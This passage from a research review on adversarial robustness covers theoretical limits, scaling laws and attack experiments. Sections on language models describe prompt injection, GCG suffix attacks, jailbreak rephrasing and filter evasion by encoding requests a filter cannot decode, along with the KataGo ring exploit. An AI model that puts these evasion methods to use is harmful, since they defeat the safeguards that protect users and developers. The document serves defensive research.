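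*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes theories like this one, where adversarial examples follow from ordinary errors, from limits that apply even to a classifier with no errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that covers every classifier. Their pictures fill a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density its pictures reach anywhere, compared with pictures spread evenly through the cube. Pure static has U = 1. For a random picture from the class, the chance that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer somewhere within Euclidean distance ε is at least

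1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

The other labels fill at least half the cube, and a region that large comes within a short distance of nearly every point, so only a tiny volume remains where a picture could be safe. With U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.97% of pictures are unsafe.

The weak point is U, because a class whose pictures are very alike could fit entirely inside the safe volume. Suppose a class uses only half the range of each pixel. CIFAR-10-sized pictures have 3,072 pixel values, so U would be 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε passed about 18. Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves a picture by only 1.74. Real pictures are probably far more concentrated than this, since neighboring pixels tend to match.

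The same formula applies when researchers measure an attack by its largest change to any pixel, as in the standard CIFAR-10 test, but it is useless there because at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number even for pure static. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a sharper formula for classes that take up a small part of the cube, but it also requires the pictures to be spread out.

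Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that extra pixels make models easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary classifiers did become easier to fool, but they proved that the underlying limit on robustness stays the same if the allowed change grows in step with the picture. CIFAR-10 pictures have slightly fewer pixel values than MNIST digits doubled in width and height, yet their classifiers are much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. So the variety of pictures within a class seems to matter more than the number of pixels. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

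*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) gives a similar result for strings of bits. An attacker who can flip on the order of √d of the d bits can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. The result assumes that every string is equally likely, which is even less true of text than of pictures.

### Accuracy against robustness

Even if robust classifiers exist, they may have to be less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) for a task with one strong clue and many weak ones. The label is +1 or −1, and the strong clue matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each weak clue is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

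A single weak clue barely helps predict the label, but the average of many predicts it well. With 10,000 weak clues and η = 0.03, the average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so it gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can move the average to three standard deviations on the wrong side. The same shift hardly affects the strong clue, because its value is always +1 or −1.

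The theorem states that a classifier with standard error δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). (Here δ is an error rate, not a change to a picture.) Take p = 95% and δ = 1%:

- In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong clue is wrong and the weak clues contradict it. The classifier can side with the strong clue in at most a fifth of these cases, or its errors would exceed 1%.
- After the attack, the weak clues contradict the strong one in the 95% of examples where the strong clue is right. The classifier can't distinguish these from the earlier disagreements, so it again sides with the strong clue at most a fifth of the time.
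- Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

A classifier with 4% error could reach 76%, and one that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both measures. More data doesn't help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of how the examples are generated.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave cites this theorem as a reason to suspect that the most capable AI systems at any given time are especially likely to be vulnerable. If robustness always reduces accuracy, a developer who wants the most capable model will give up some robustness to get it. But the theorem assumes that the only robust clue is wrong fairly often. If some robust clue identified every cat, a classifier could use it without losing accuracy.

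Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real pictures. They searched four datasets for the closest pair of training pictures with different labels, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Closest pair with different labels |
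|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In every row, the closest two pictures with different labels are more than twice the attack size apart, so no picture can be within the attack size of two pictures with different labels.

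Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. Their classifier gives each picture the label of the class with the nearest member. If the classes are more than 2r apart, a picture changed by r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same.

However, building this classifier requires knowing every possible picture in each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite samples, and that the full classes might be closer together. This weakens their reply because classes can look well separated in a sample even when no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. If we drew 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' task, with its 10,000 weak clues, any two examples with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one clue,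 while the attack can change each clue by at most 0.06. The classes would therefore look well separated, although high accuracy and high robustness are provably incompatible in this task.

Their training experiments are more convincing. The most robust methods did much better on training pictures than on test pictures. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy on the test pictures. If those methods had already reached an unavoidable trade-off, dropout couldn't have improved both. The record holders on the standard CIFAR-10 test have also improved on both measures since 2018, so researchers hadn't reached whatever trade-off exists for photographs.

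### Patterns that people ignore

The weak clues in that task illustrate a broader account of adversarial examples, proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019). On this account, images contain patterns that predict the label but that people ignore, and a small change to the image can reverse them. Training for accuracy does not stop a model from using these patterns. An adversarial example then contains real evidence for the wrong label.

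This would explain why a picture that fools one model often fools another, since both would have learned the same fragile patterns. Tsipras and colleagues also found some support for this idea on MNIST. When they trained a simple model only on features that were fairly well correlated with the label, it was robust without adversarial training. As they added weaker features, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

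If the account is right, better ordinary training won't remove adversarial examples, because the fragile features a model learns help it make accurate predictions. Developers would have to stop the model from using those features, which adversarial training does indirectly, and lose whatever accuracy they provided. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) analyzes mathematical models in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from such features. A full remedy would also have to replace them with robust features, which nobody has a general way of finding.

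The account can't explain every adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues' spheres contain no hidden patterns, and adversarial examples arose there because the standard network had learned a simple rule slightly wrong. Tsipras and colleagues add that a model trained on limited data can learn brittle features from noise. In both cases, more data or better generalization should help.

### Human vision

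People are the most familiar evidence that robust classification is possible. Bubeck and colleagues use this evidence to question *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, a 2018 paper in which Fawzi and colleagues proved another limit on the robustness of every classifier. The proof assumes that pictures come from a generator that takes random numbers as input, and that small changes to the numbers make only small changes to the picture. If people are robust, the generator for real photographs must be much less smooth than the proof assumes, and the limit becomes too weak to matter.

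People are robust on the standard test partly by definition, because they decide the correct labels and the threat model allows only changes they would hardly notice. Their robustness still shows that a robust classifier exists, since the process a person's brain uses to label a picture is one.

It is less clear how good that classifier is. Bubeck and colleagues concede that people make some errors, and most of Fort's lecture audience agreed with his model's "mistakes" on two attacked pictures. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using the fragile patterns that people ignore. So human vision doesn't show that a robust classifier can be as accurate as the best ordinary one.

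People may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples that nobody has found, as Gleave suggested. Guo and colleagues raise a related possibility in the title of a 2022 paper, *Adversarially Trained Neural Representations May Already Be As Robust As Corresponding Biological Neural Representations*. Even if human vision is very robust, gradient descent might not be able to find an equally robust classifier from 50,000 labeled pictures.

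### The cost in data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out how much extra data robustness needs in a simple case. Each example has d values, and each value combines a signal of size about 1, whose sign depends on the class, with noise of standard deviation about d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise is much larger than the signal.

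One labeled example is enough to classify ordinary examples with at most 1% error. The learner keeps it as a template and checks whether each new example matches it. The template is mostly noise, but the noise helps about as often as it hurts, so its effects largely cancel out over thousands of values.

An attacker can push every value against the template, including the noisy parts, so the noise no longer averages out. A rough calculation shows what this costs:

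- The signal adds up to about d over all the values.
- With one example as the template, an attacker who shifts each value by ε can subtract about ε · d · d^(1/4).
- Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the attacker can subtract only about ε · d^(5/4) / √n.
- This falls below d once n is larger than about ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed ε, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, whatever the learning algorithm or kind of model. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55, though the exact multiple depends on constants.

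Robust learning doesn't always need more data. Schmidt and colleagues also analyzed examples whose values are all +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two erases any change smaller than 1, and with this step robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step made a network almost as robust as the best networks of the time against changes of 0.1. CIFAR-10 pictures aren't black and white, and an adversarially trained model classified nearly all attacked training pictures correctly but only 47% of attacked test pictures.

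They concluded that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly. That conclusion has held up well, since extra training images later produced most of the gains on the leaderboard. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies generalization to new examples as the main difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data.

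Learning theorists have more general results, based on the VC dimension, which measures the richness of a family of classification rules. The number of examples that ordinary learning needs is roughly proportional to this dimension. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that any family with a finite VC dimension can also be learned robustly, although the learner may have to choose a rule from outside the family. Two later papers sharpen the estimate of how many examples this takes. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reports that a number proportional to the VC dimension is enough if the learner trains several classifiers on random samples of the data and combines them. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) claims the best possible rate, and its authors developed the main ideas in long exchanges with two AI models, ChatGPT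 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

These results are consistent with the √d gap. VC theory gives a number of examples that is enough for any distribution of data. For linear rules that number is roughly d, which is well above √d. Schmidt and colleagues chose a case where ordinary learning needs unusually few examples. The VC results are encouraging about the amount of data needed, but they don't limit computing time or show that any particular family of rules contains a good robust rule for photographs.

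### The cost in model size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smooth models have to be large. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a model with m adjustable numbers, or parameters, trains on n examples with d values each. If it fits the training labels so closely that it also fits some of their random noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

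√(nd / m)

A model needs only about n parameters to fit the labels at all, but about nd to fit them smoothly.

On high-dimensional data, a single smooth function gives almost the same output nearly everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match n random labels. The proof shows that the probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the dimension of the data and L is the function's Lipschitz constant. A model with m parameters can represent roughly exp(m) meaningfully different functions, so a match becomes likely only when m reaches about nd/L².

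Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, though they called the estimate "highly speculative". Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. For MNIST, the same reasoning gives 1 million to 10 million parameters, while Madry and colleagues' networks became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million. The MNIST estimate is a little high, but much closer than the roughly 10,000 suggested by the usual rule of one parameter per training example.

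The theorem doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise, as Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge. It also assumes that smooth functions are nearly constant on the data. Without this assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) could prove only a weaker limit of √(n/m), which no longer implies that a smooth model must be d times larger. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later extension from squared error to the losses commonly used for classification. In all these versions, the theorem gives a minimum size but doesn't guarantee that a model above it will be robust.

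### Limits on computation

Even with plenty of data and a big enough model, training a robust classifier could take impossibly long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task in which a simple linear rule classifies ordinary examples, a robust classifier exists, and a moderate amount of data is enough to identify it. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as standard gradient descent does, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

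They hid the difference between the classes in a few random directions within high-dimensional noise. The classes are far apart along those directions, but many of their averages match those of plain noise, so the algorithm has almost no information about which directions matter. The linear rule works only because of a faint signal that a small attack can erase. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), built a task that is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption, even though its robust classifier can tolerate changes about as large as the examples themselves.

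Both papers show that a robust classifier can exist for a task and still be practically impossible to find. Human vision therefore can't settle whether we can find one for photographs. However, the tasks in these papers had to be designed carefully. Neither paper shows that classifying photographs is such a task, and there is no sign that the difference between a cat and a dog is hidden in the same way.

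Cryptography is more relevant when attackers can deliberately hide things, as they can in messages to a language model. Developers often protect these models with a filter that checks each prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) argues that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some models no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly, an attacker disguises a request so that the model can decode it but a filter with less computing power can't. The argument is weaker against a check that can do as much computation as the model it protects.

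*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, which process a prompt before it reaches the model. It proves that a wrapper can't eliminate every failure if it is continuous (it treats similar prompts similarly) and keeps the model useful. Intuitively, a continuous wrapper that leaves all safe prompts alone must also leave alone the borderline prompts next to them. But text comes in separate tokens, so it isn't obvious what continuity should mean for prompts, and a filter that blocks some prompts outright isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

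### Which limits apply to real systems

None of these theorems rules out robustness on the standard CIFAR-10 test. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem would rule it out if pictures were spread out enough, but real pictures aren't, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples exist for changes of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust in their task, and photographs may have a mild version of this problem when their subject is unclear. The filtering theorems rule out perfect protection under their assumptions, but they don't rule out a filter that stops most attacks.

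The theorems on data and model size don't rule out robustness, but they show that it requires more data and larger models. The spheres theorem similarly shows that it requires an extremely low error rate. These results best fit the benchmark record, since scores rose again once researchers had more and better training images. Efficient robust training might be impossible for some natural task, but so far the computational hardness theorems apply only to tasks that researchers constructed to prove them.

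Mathematics therefore supports the intractability explanation less than the number of theorems might suggest. Demanding enough requirements would still be a good reason not to rely on robustness, because developers might be unable to meet them before they need to align advanced AI. Gleave put the chance that nobody ever solves adversarial robustness at 35%, even though he counted it as solved once attackers could no longer cause catastrophes in practice. The theorems on image classifiers can't confirm or refute that estimate, because they count every wrong label as a failure, while his definition allows mistakes with limited consequences.

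## Experiments with more compute, data and training

The leaderboard scores and the theorems both suggest that robustness requires large models and a great deal of data. If it requires nothing else, a developer with enough money could achieve it. Researchers can estimate the cost by training models of many sizes, fitting a formula to the results and extrapolating to budgets larger than anyone has spent. They can also try the same defenses on language models and game-playing programs, in case image classifiers are unusually hard to defend.

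### A scaling law for the standard CIFAR-10 test

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) carried out 238 adversarial training runs. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, and nearly all were trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured with FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones and is zero when the two sets match statistically. Their worst generator scored 35.54 and their best 1.65.

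They fitted this formula:

L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

L is a test loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. With perfect images (an FID of zero), that loss is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss (L) into robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their models, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives a ceiling of about 90% for perfect images. For the best images they could generate, the ceiling is about 84%.

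The formula also accurately predicted the losses for two generators they had left out of the fit, which is a good reason to trust it within the range they tested. They then used it to plan new runs. According to the formula, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it and was trained on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about a point. Their largest run used 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples (some of them repeats), and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. This was the record that Fort's ensemble appeared to beat.

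That run took more than 10^21 FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on the test would take about 10^30 FLOP, even with unlimited perfect images. This is up to a billion times as much, and would take 25,000 of the best chips of the time about 3,000 years.

The cost climbs so steeply because the exponents are small. If a developer divides an amount of computation C between network size and data in the best proportion, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to

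C^(−αβ/(α + β)), or about C^(−0.12)

Under the formula, ten times the computation removes only about a quarter of the remaining loss, and halving that loss takes about 370 times the computation. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, thousands of times the size of the record run, the formula gives about 80% robust accuracy with training images close in quality to the best available, and about 86% with perfect ones.

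The 90% ceiling is less certain than the large amount of compute needed. It assumes perfect training images, which nobody can generate, and is extrapolated far beyond any run in the data. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula to more of their runs, and it gives a ceiling of about 87% with the same conversion from loss to accuracy.

### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% is odd if the test is fair, because people are supposed to have no trouble with these pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attack sometimes changes what a picture shows. They asked three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 to label each of the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best model got wrong, and to say how confident they were.

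The three people often failed too. If we assume that they would have labeled correctly everything the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the formula's ceiling. The 10,000 test pictures then divide up like this:

| Attacked pictures | Number | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 7,371 | 73.7 |
| Model wrong, average person right | 1,675 | 16.7 |
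| Both wrong | 954 | 9.5 |

The model falls 26.3 points short of a perfect score, and about 9.5 of those points come from pictures that the average person also gets wrong. So a little over a third of the shortfall is a fault of the test, and the rest is a real weakness in the model.

Bartoldson and colleagues also made a stricter count, in which a picture was valid only if at least two of the four labelers got it right or one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3 points. In 39% of them, the attack had produced what looked like a different kind of object, and most people made the same mistake as the model. In the rest, it was hard to see any object clearly. Without the invalid pictures, the model scores 79.49% and the average person 96.46%.

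These figures are rough. Three colleagues are a small sample, and people got perhaps one in nine of these pictures wrong even before any attack, which would account for about 3 of the 9.5 points. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the model.

The finding helps explain why scores have leveled off near the top, but it can't explain most of the shortfall. The best model of the time still failed on about 1,700 pictures that the average person gets right.

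### Other results on image models

Nobody seems to have refitted the law since 2024. A smaller study from about the same time, Debenedetti and colleagues' *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, came to a similar conclusion.

ImageNet may have more room for improvement than CIFAR-10. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a project that adversarially trained a network of about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy at 4/255, about nine points above the best ImageNet model on RobustBench. This is a large gain from scale alone, on a harder dataset than CIFAR-10, so a scaling law found on CIFAR-10 shouldn't be assumed to hold for all images.

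*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across many image models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a fall of about 13 percentage points in the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. The "attacks" in that average were random noise, geometric masks, pasted objects and standard sets of corrupted or stylized pictures. None of them searches for the particular model's mistakes, so the trend is better evidence about how models handle unusual inputs than about the worst case.

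### Model size in language models

Language models offer a better test of whether size helps, because developers have released families of them in many sizes. For *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. They turned most of them into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review was positive, because it is clear when an attack on a classifier has worked.

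The main attack, called GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of the text. It uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. This is about the closest text equivalent of the attack on pixels.

Model size alone was an unreliable defense. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

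Later studies of other attacks found similar results. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of one model family and found that the benefit of size depended on the attack. *INFUSE* (2026) tested prompt injection, in which someone tries to divert a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the model reads. The larger model was harder to attack in two families, but in a third, attacks succeeded 20.9% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters and 25.7% of the time on one with 32 billion. These results give little support to the assumption, which Gleave criticized in 2023, that models will become robust as they grow.

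### Attack against defense

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. Howe and colleagues used the simple recipe that Gleave described, with 200 newly attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to process.

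But attackers can use more compute too. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to fool a model 2% of the time, and how this changes as the developer uses more for adversarial training. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the results for each model fall roughly on a line with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much compute would only double the amount the attacker needs. At every model size they tested, an attacker could keep up by increasing compute by a smaller factor than the developer did.

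The lines moved in the defender's favor as models grew. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, though Howe and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extrapolation.

The slopes also leave out an advantage for the defender. A developer does adversarial training once, while the attacker in these experiments has to spend compute on every input. In one spam experiment, adversarial training used 0.001% as much compute as training the original model. Before adversarial training, an attack that used 0.0001% of the original training compute on each email worked half the time. Afterwards, it worked less than 10% of the time. The whole defense therefore took about as much compute as attacking ten emails. This advantage disappears if one attack works on many inputs, as a good jailbreak often does.

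In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalyzed the same data following a preregistered plan. He found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for adversarial training and about ten times as much for its original training, since every model in this family learned from the same amount of text. Defense therefore takes a smaller share of the total computation as models grow. The result is encouraging, but it concerns the computation needed to reach a fixed target, and a determined attacker would use more computation as well. It also comes from one preprint about small classifiers, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

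Howe and colleagues found a more serious limitation when they changed where the attack appeared in the text. They had trained the models on text with hostile tokens at the end. When they put the tokens 90% of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When they put the tokens at the beginning, no model reliably stayed robust. This is worrying because a person would regard these as the same trick.

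### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra computation protects the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models from attacks. They did no adversarial training for these tasks. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker could write anything there and tried to make the model answer 42.

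For a fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions. Reasoning also improves a model's ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers tends to make theirs worse. Among the language-model experiments, these results come closest to the jump in performance that a new kind of method might bring.

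The gain mostly disappeared when the attacker sought forbidden advice. An automated attacker that could rephrase its requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame the test more than the model, because if the attacker removes the harmful purpose from a question about privacy tools, for example, a useful answer may not break any rule. That is plausible for some of the questions, but developers must also handle ambiguous requests, and extra reasoning can't settle cases where the rules are unclear.

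They also asked forty people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The average number of attempts before a success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, but hardly changed across the three middle levels. This is an improvement, but someone willing to make eleven attempts may well be willing to make twenty-three.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on twelve open models. They set the length of the reasoning by cutting it off or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. One model resisted about 35% of prompt injections with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Like Zaremba and colleagues, they found no clear gain on harmful requests.

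Their next finding was less welcome. If an attacker can read the reasoning, more of it can make things worse, because every extra token is another chance to write down something the attacker wants. If each token carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one slip in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token carries an independent one-in-ten-thousand risk of a slip, the chance of at least one slip is 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues counted slips in the reasoning as failures, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning lengthened over that range. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret key that appears in the reasoning has leaked, but a hidden instruction that appears there may do no harm if the model doesn't follow it.

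For each of several models, *D-REX* (2025) sorted jailbreak attempts by how long the model had reasoned. Longer reasoning was not consistently linked to whether the jailbreak succeeded. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that controls reasoning length, since a model may reason longer about harder cases, but it fits the poor results on harmful requests.

Altered images were another weakness. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that can see images on pictures that other researchers had altered to fool a different system. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), who come from Bartoldson's group and include Fort, point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the model's failure rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning shown. They argue that reasoning helps a model follow its instructions, but only if the model can still make sense of the altered input.

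McDonald and colleagues tested three vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model saw a picture containing a written insult, and the attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat it. The researchers then added a warning to ignore any text in the picture. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher the further the attack is from succeeding. After 300 attack steps, the loss for the most robust model was 21.1 with the warning, compared with 12.4 without it. The warning made almost no difference for the model with the middle level of robustness, and the model without adversarial training repeated the insult despite it.

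If they are right, longer reasoning can't replace adversarial training against strong attacks, because it only works well on models that are already somewhat robust. But it makes that robustness more valuable, so a developer who judged adversarial training by how well it protects a model that answers immediately would underestimate its benefit.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs should be good candidates for robustness. In every game an opponent is trying to make them fail, and they practice against copies of themselves, which is a kind of adversarial training. They also search through possible continuations before each move, and with unlimited search they would play perfectly.

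In 2022 Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. The adversary also beat two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, without being trained against them.

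The adversary did this without being good at Go in general. In the best-known form of the attack, it gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo had not learned to defend against this through self-play, presumably because its copies had the same weakness and so never exploited it.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix that blind spot. They trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the attack. They alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo to beat them. They also replaced the program's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but none held up against an adversary trained specifically to beat the new version. Most of the reliable new attacks were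 variations on the same ring.

The game results are stronger evidence against scaling than the image results. The test was fair, because a lost game is clearly a failure, and the programs were already far better than people at their task. Tseng and colleagues also knew what kind of mistake they were trying to fix. The experiments don't rule out that further training would work, but the retrained programs learned to handle particular examples of the trick much more readily than the trick in general.

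### The injury classifier

The injury classifier was a direct attempt to use adversarial training for AI safety. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had a language model continue short pieces of fiction and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. They chose this task as practice for ones where a single failure might be catastrophic. They hoped the classifier would almost never fail, even when people tried to fool it.

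Even before adversarial training, the filter cut the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003% on ordinary stories, close to the smallest rate Ziegler and colleagues could measure. Contractors then wrote stories to fool the classifier, some with the help of a tool that suggested changes of wording, and the researchers trained the classifier on the successful ones. After this training, the time a contractor took to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

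The time needed to defeat the classifier had doubled with no loss of performance on ordinary stories, but someone could still defeat it in under an hour, so it was a long way from being a classifier that almost never fails. Gleave later cited the project as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of adversarial training.

Some critics thought Redwood should have taken the long record of broken image defenses as a warning. Other people in the field replied that this was the wrong comparison and that a better one was earlier work on text, including projects at Meta, in which people wrote examples to fool a model and developers trained the model on them. One critic accepted that comparison and guessed there had been about a hundred such papers, but still considered the approach underexplored.

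Some evidence suggested that Redwood had improved on this earlier work. One person who had tried both systems could fool Meta's classifier by hand in about ten minutes, but needed Redwood's tools to fool the injury classifier.

Redwood's aim was also narrower than the usual one in image research. It mainly wanted to remove mistakes that the model had enough knowledge to avoid. For example, if a story mentioned that a man's mitochondria had left his body, a model with no knowledge of biology might not recognize the injury, and Redwood would have forgiven that mistake. It seemed possible to remove all the avoidable mistakes even if nobody could remove every mistake. In practice the distinction was hard to draw, so it didn't make the goal much easier to reach.

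Both sides had a point, because they were predicting different things. The record on images was a good guide to whether determined people would still find failures, but a poor guide to how much harder their job would become, for which the earlier text projects were more useful. The critics were right about Redwood's original goal of near-perfect reliability, which no reference class gave much reason to expect. But if the goal is to make attacks take more effort, doubling the time they take is a decent result for a first attempt.

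The later experiments by Howe and colleagues suggest that automated attacks can improve a classifier's robustness further, since they are much cheaper than contractors and a developer can run many more of them. The experiments don't show that such a classifier would withstand Redwood's test, because Howe and colleagues mostly measured robustness to attacks like those used in training, while Redwood's contractors could write any story they could think of.

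### What more of the same would buy

For images, closing the gap would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Adversarial training uses about nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training in Bartoldson and colleagues' setup. Even without this overhead, a human-level model would need more than ten million times the compute of their record run. They concluded that further progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms and network designs. Their own work slightly supports this, since better planning let them match the old record with 20% less compute.

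Language models seem to take less compute to defend, at least against known attacks, and the extra compute may shrink relative to the rest of training as models grow. But more compute doesn't easily protect a model from attacks that nobody included in its training. Zaremba and colleagues object to adversarial training in general because the developer has to know in advance what kinds of changes an attacker might make. Moving the hostile tokens to the front of the text was enough to defeat the models in Howe and colleagues' experiments, and a new version of a known trick defeated the retrained Go programs.

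These results make it hard to justify an alignment plan that needs near-perfect robustness and relies on scaling up adversarial training to get it. They are less discouraging about further research. If every approach had reached a hard limit, we would not expect steady returns from scale, a useful new method in longer reasoning, or a large difference in robustness between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. An extra year of work would probably do more good if spent on making defenses generalize to unfamiliar attacks than on setting another record against familiar ones.

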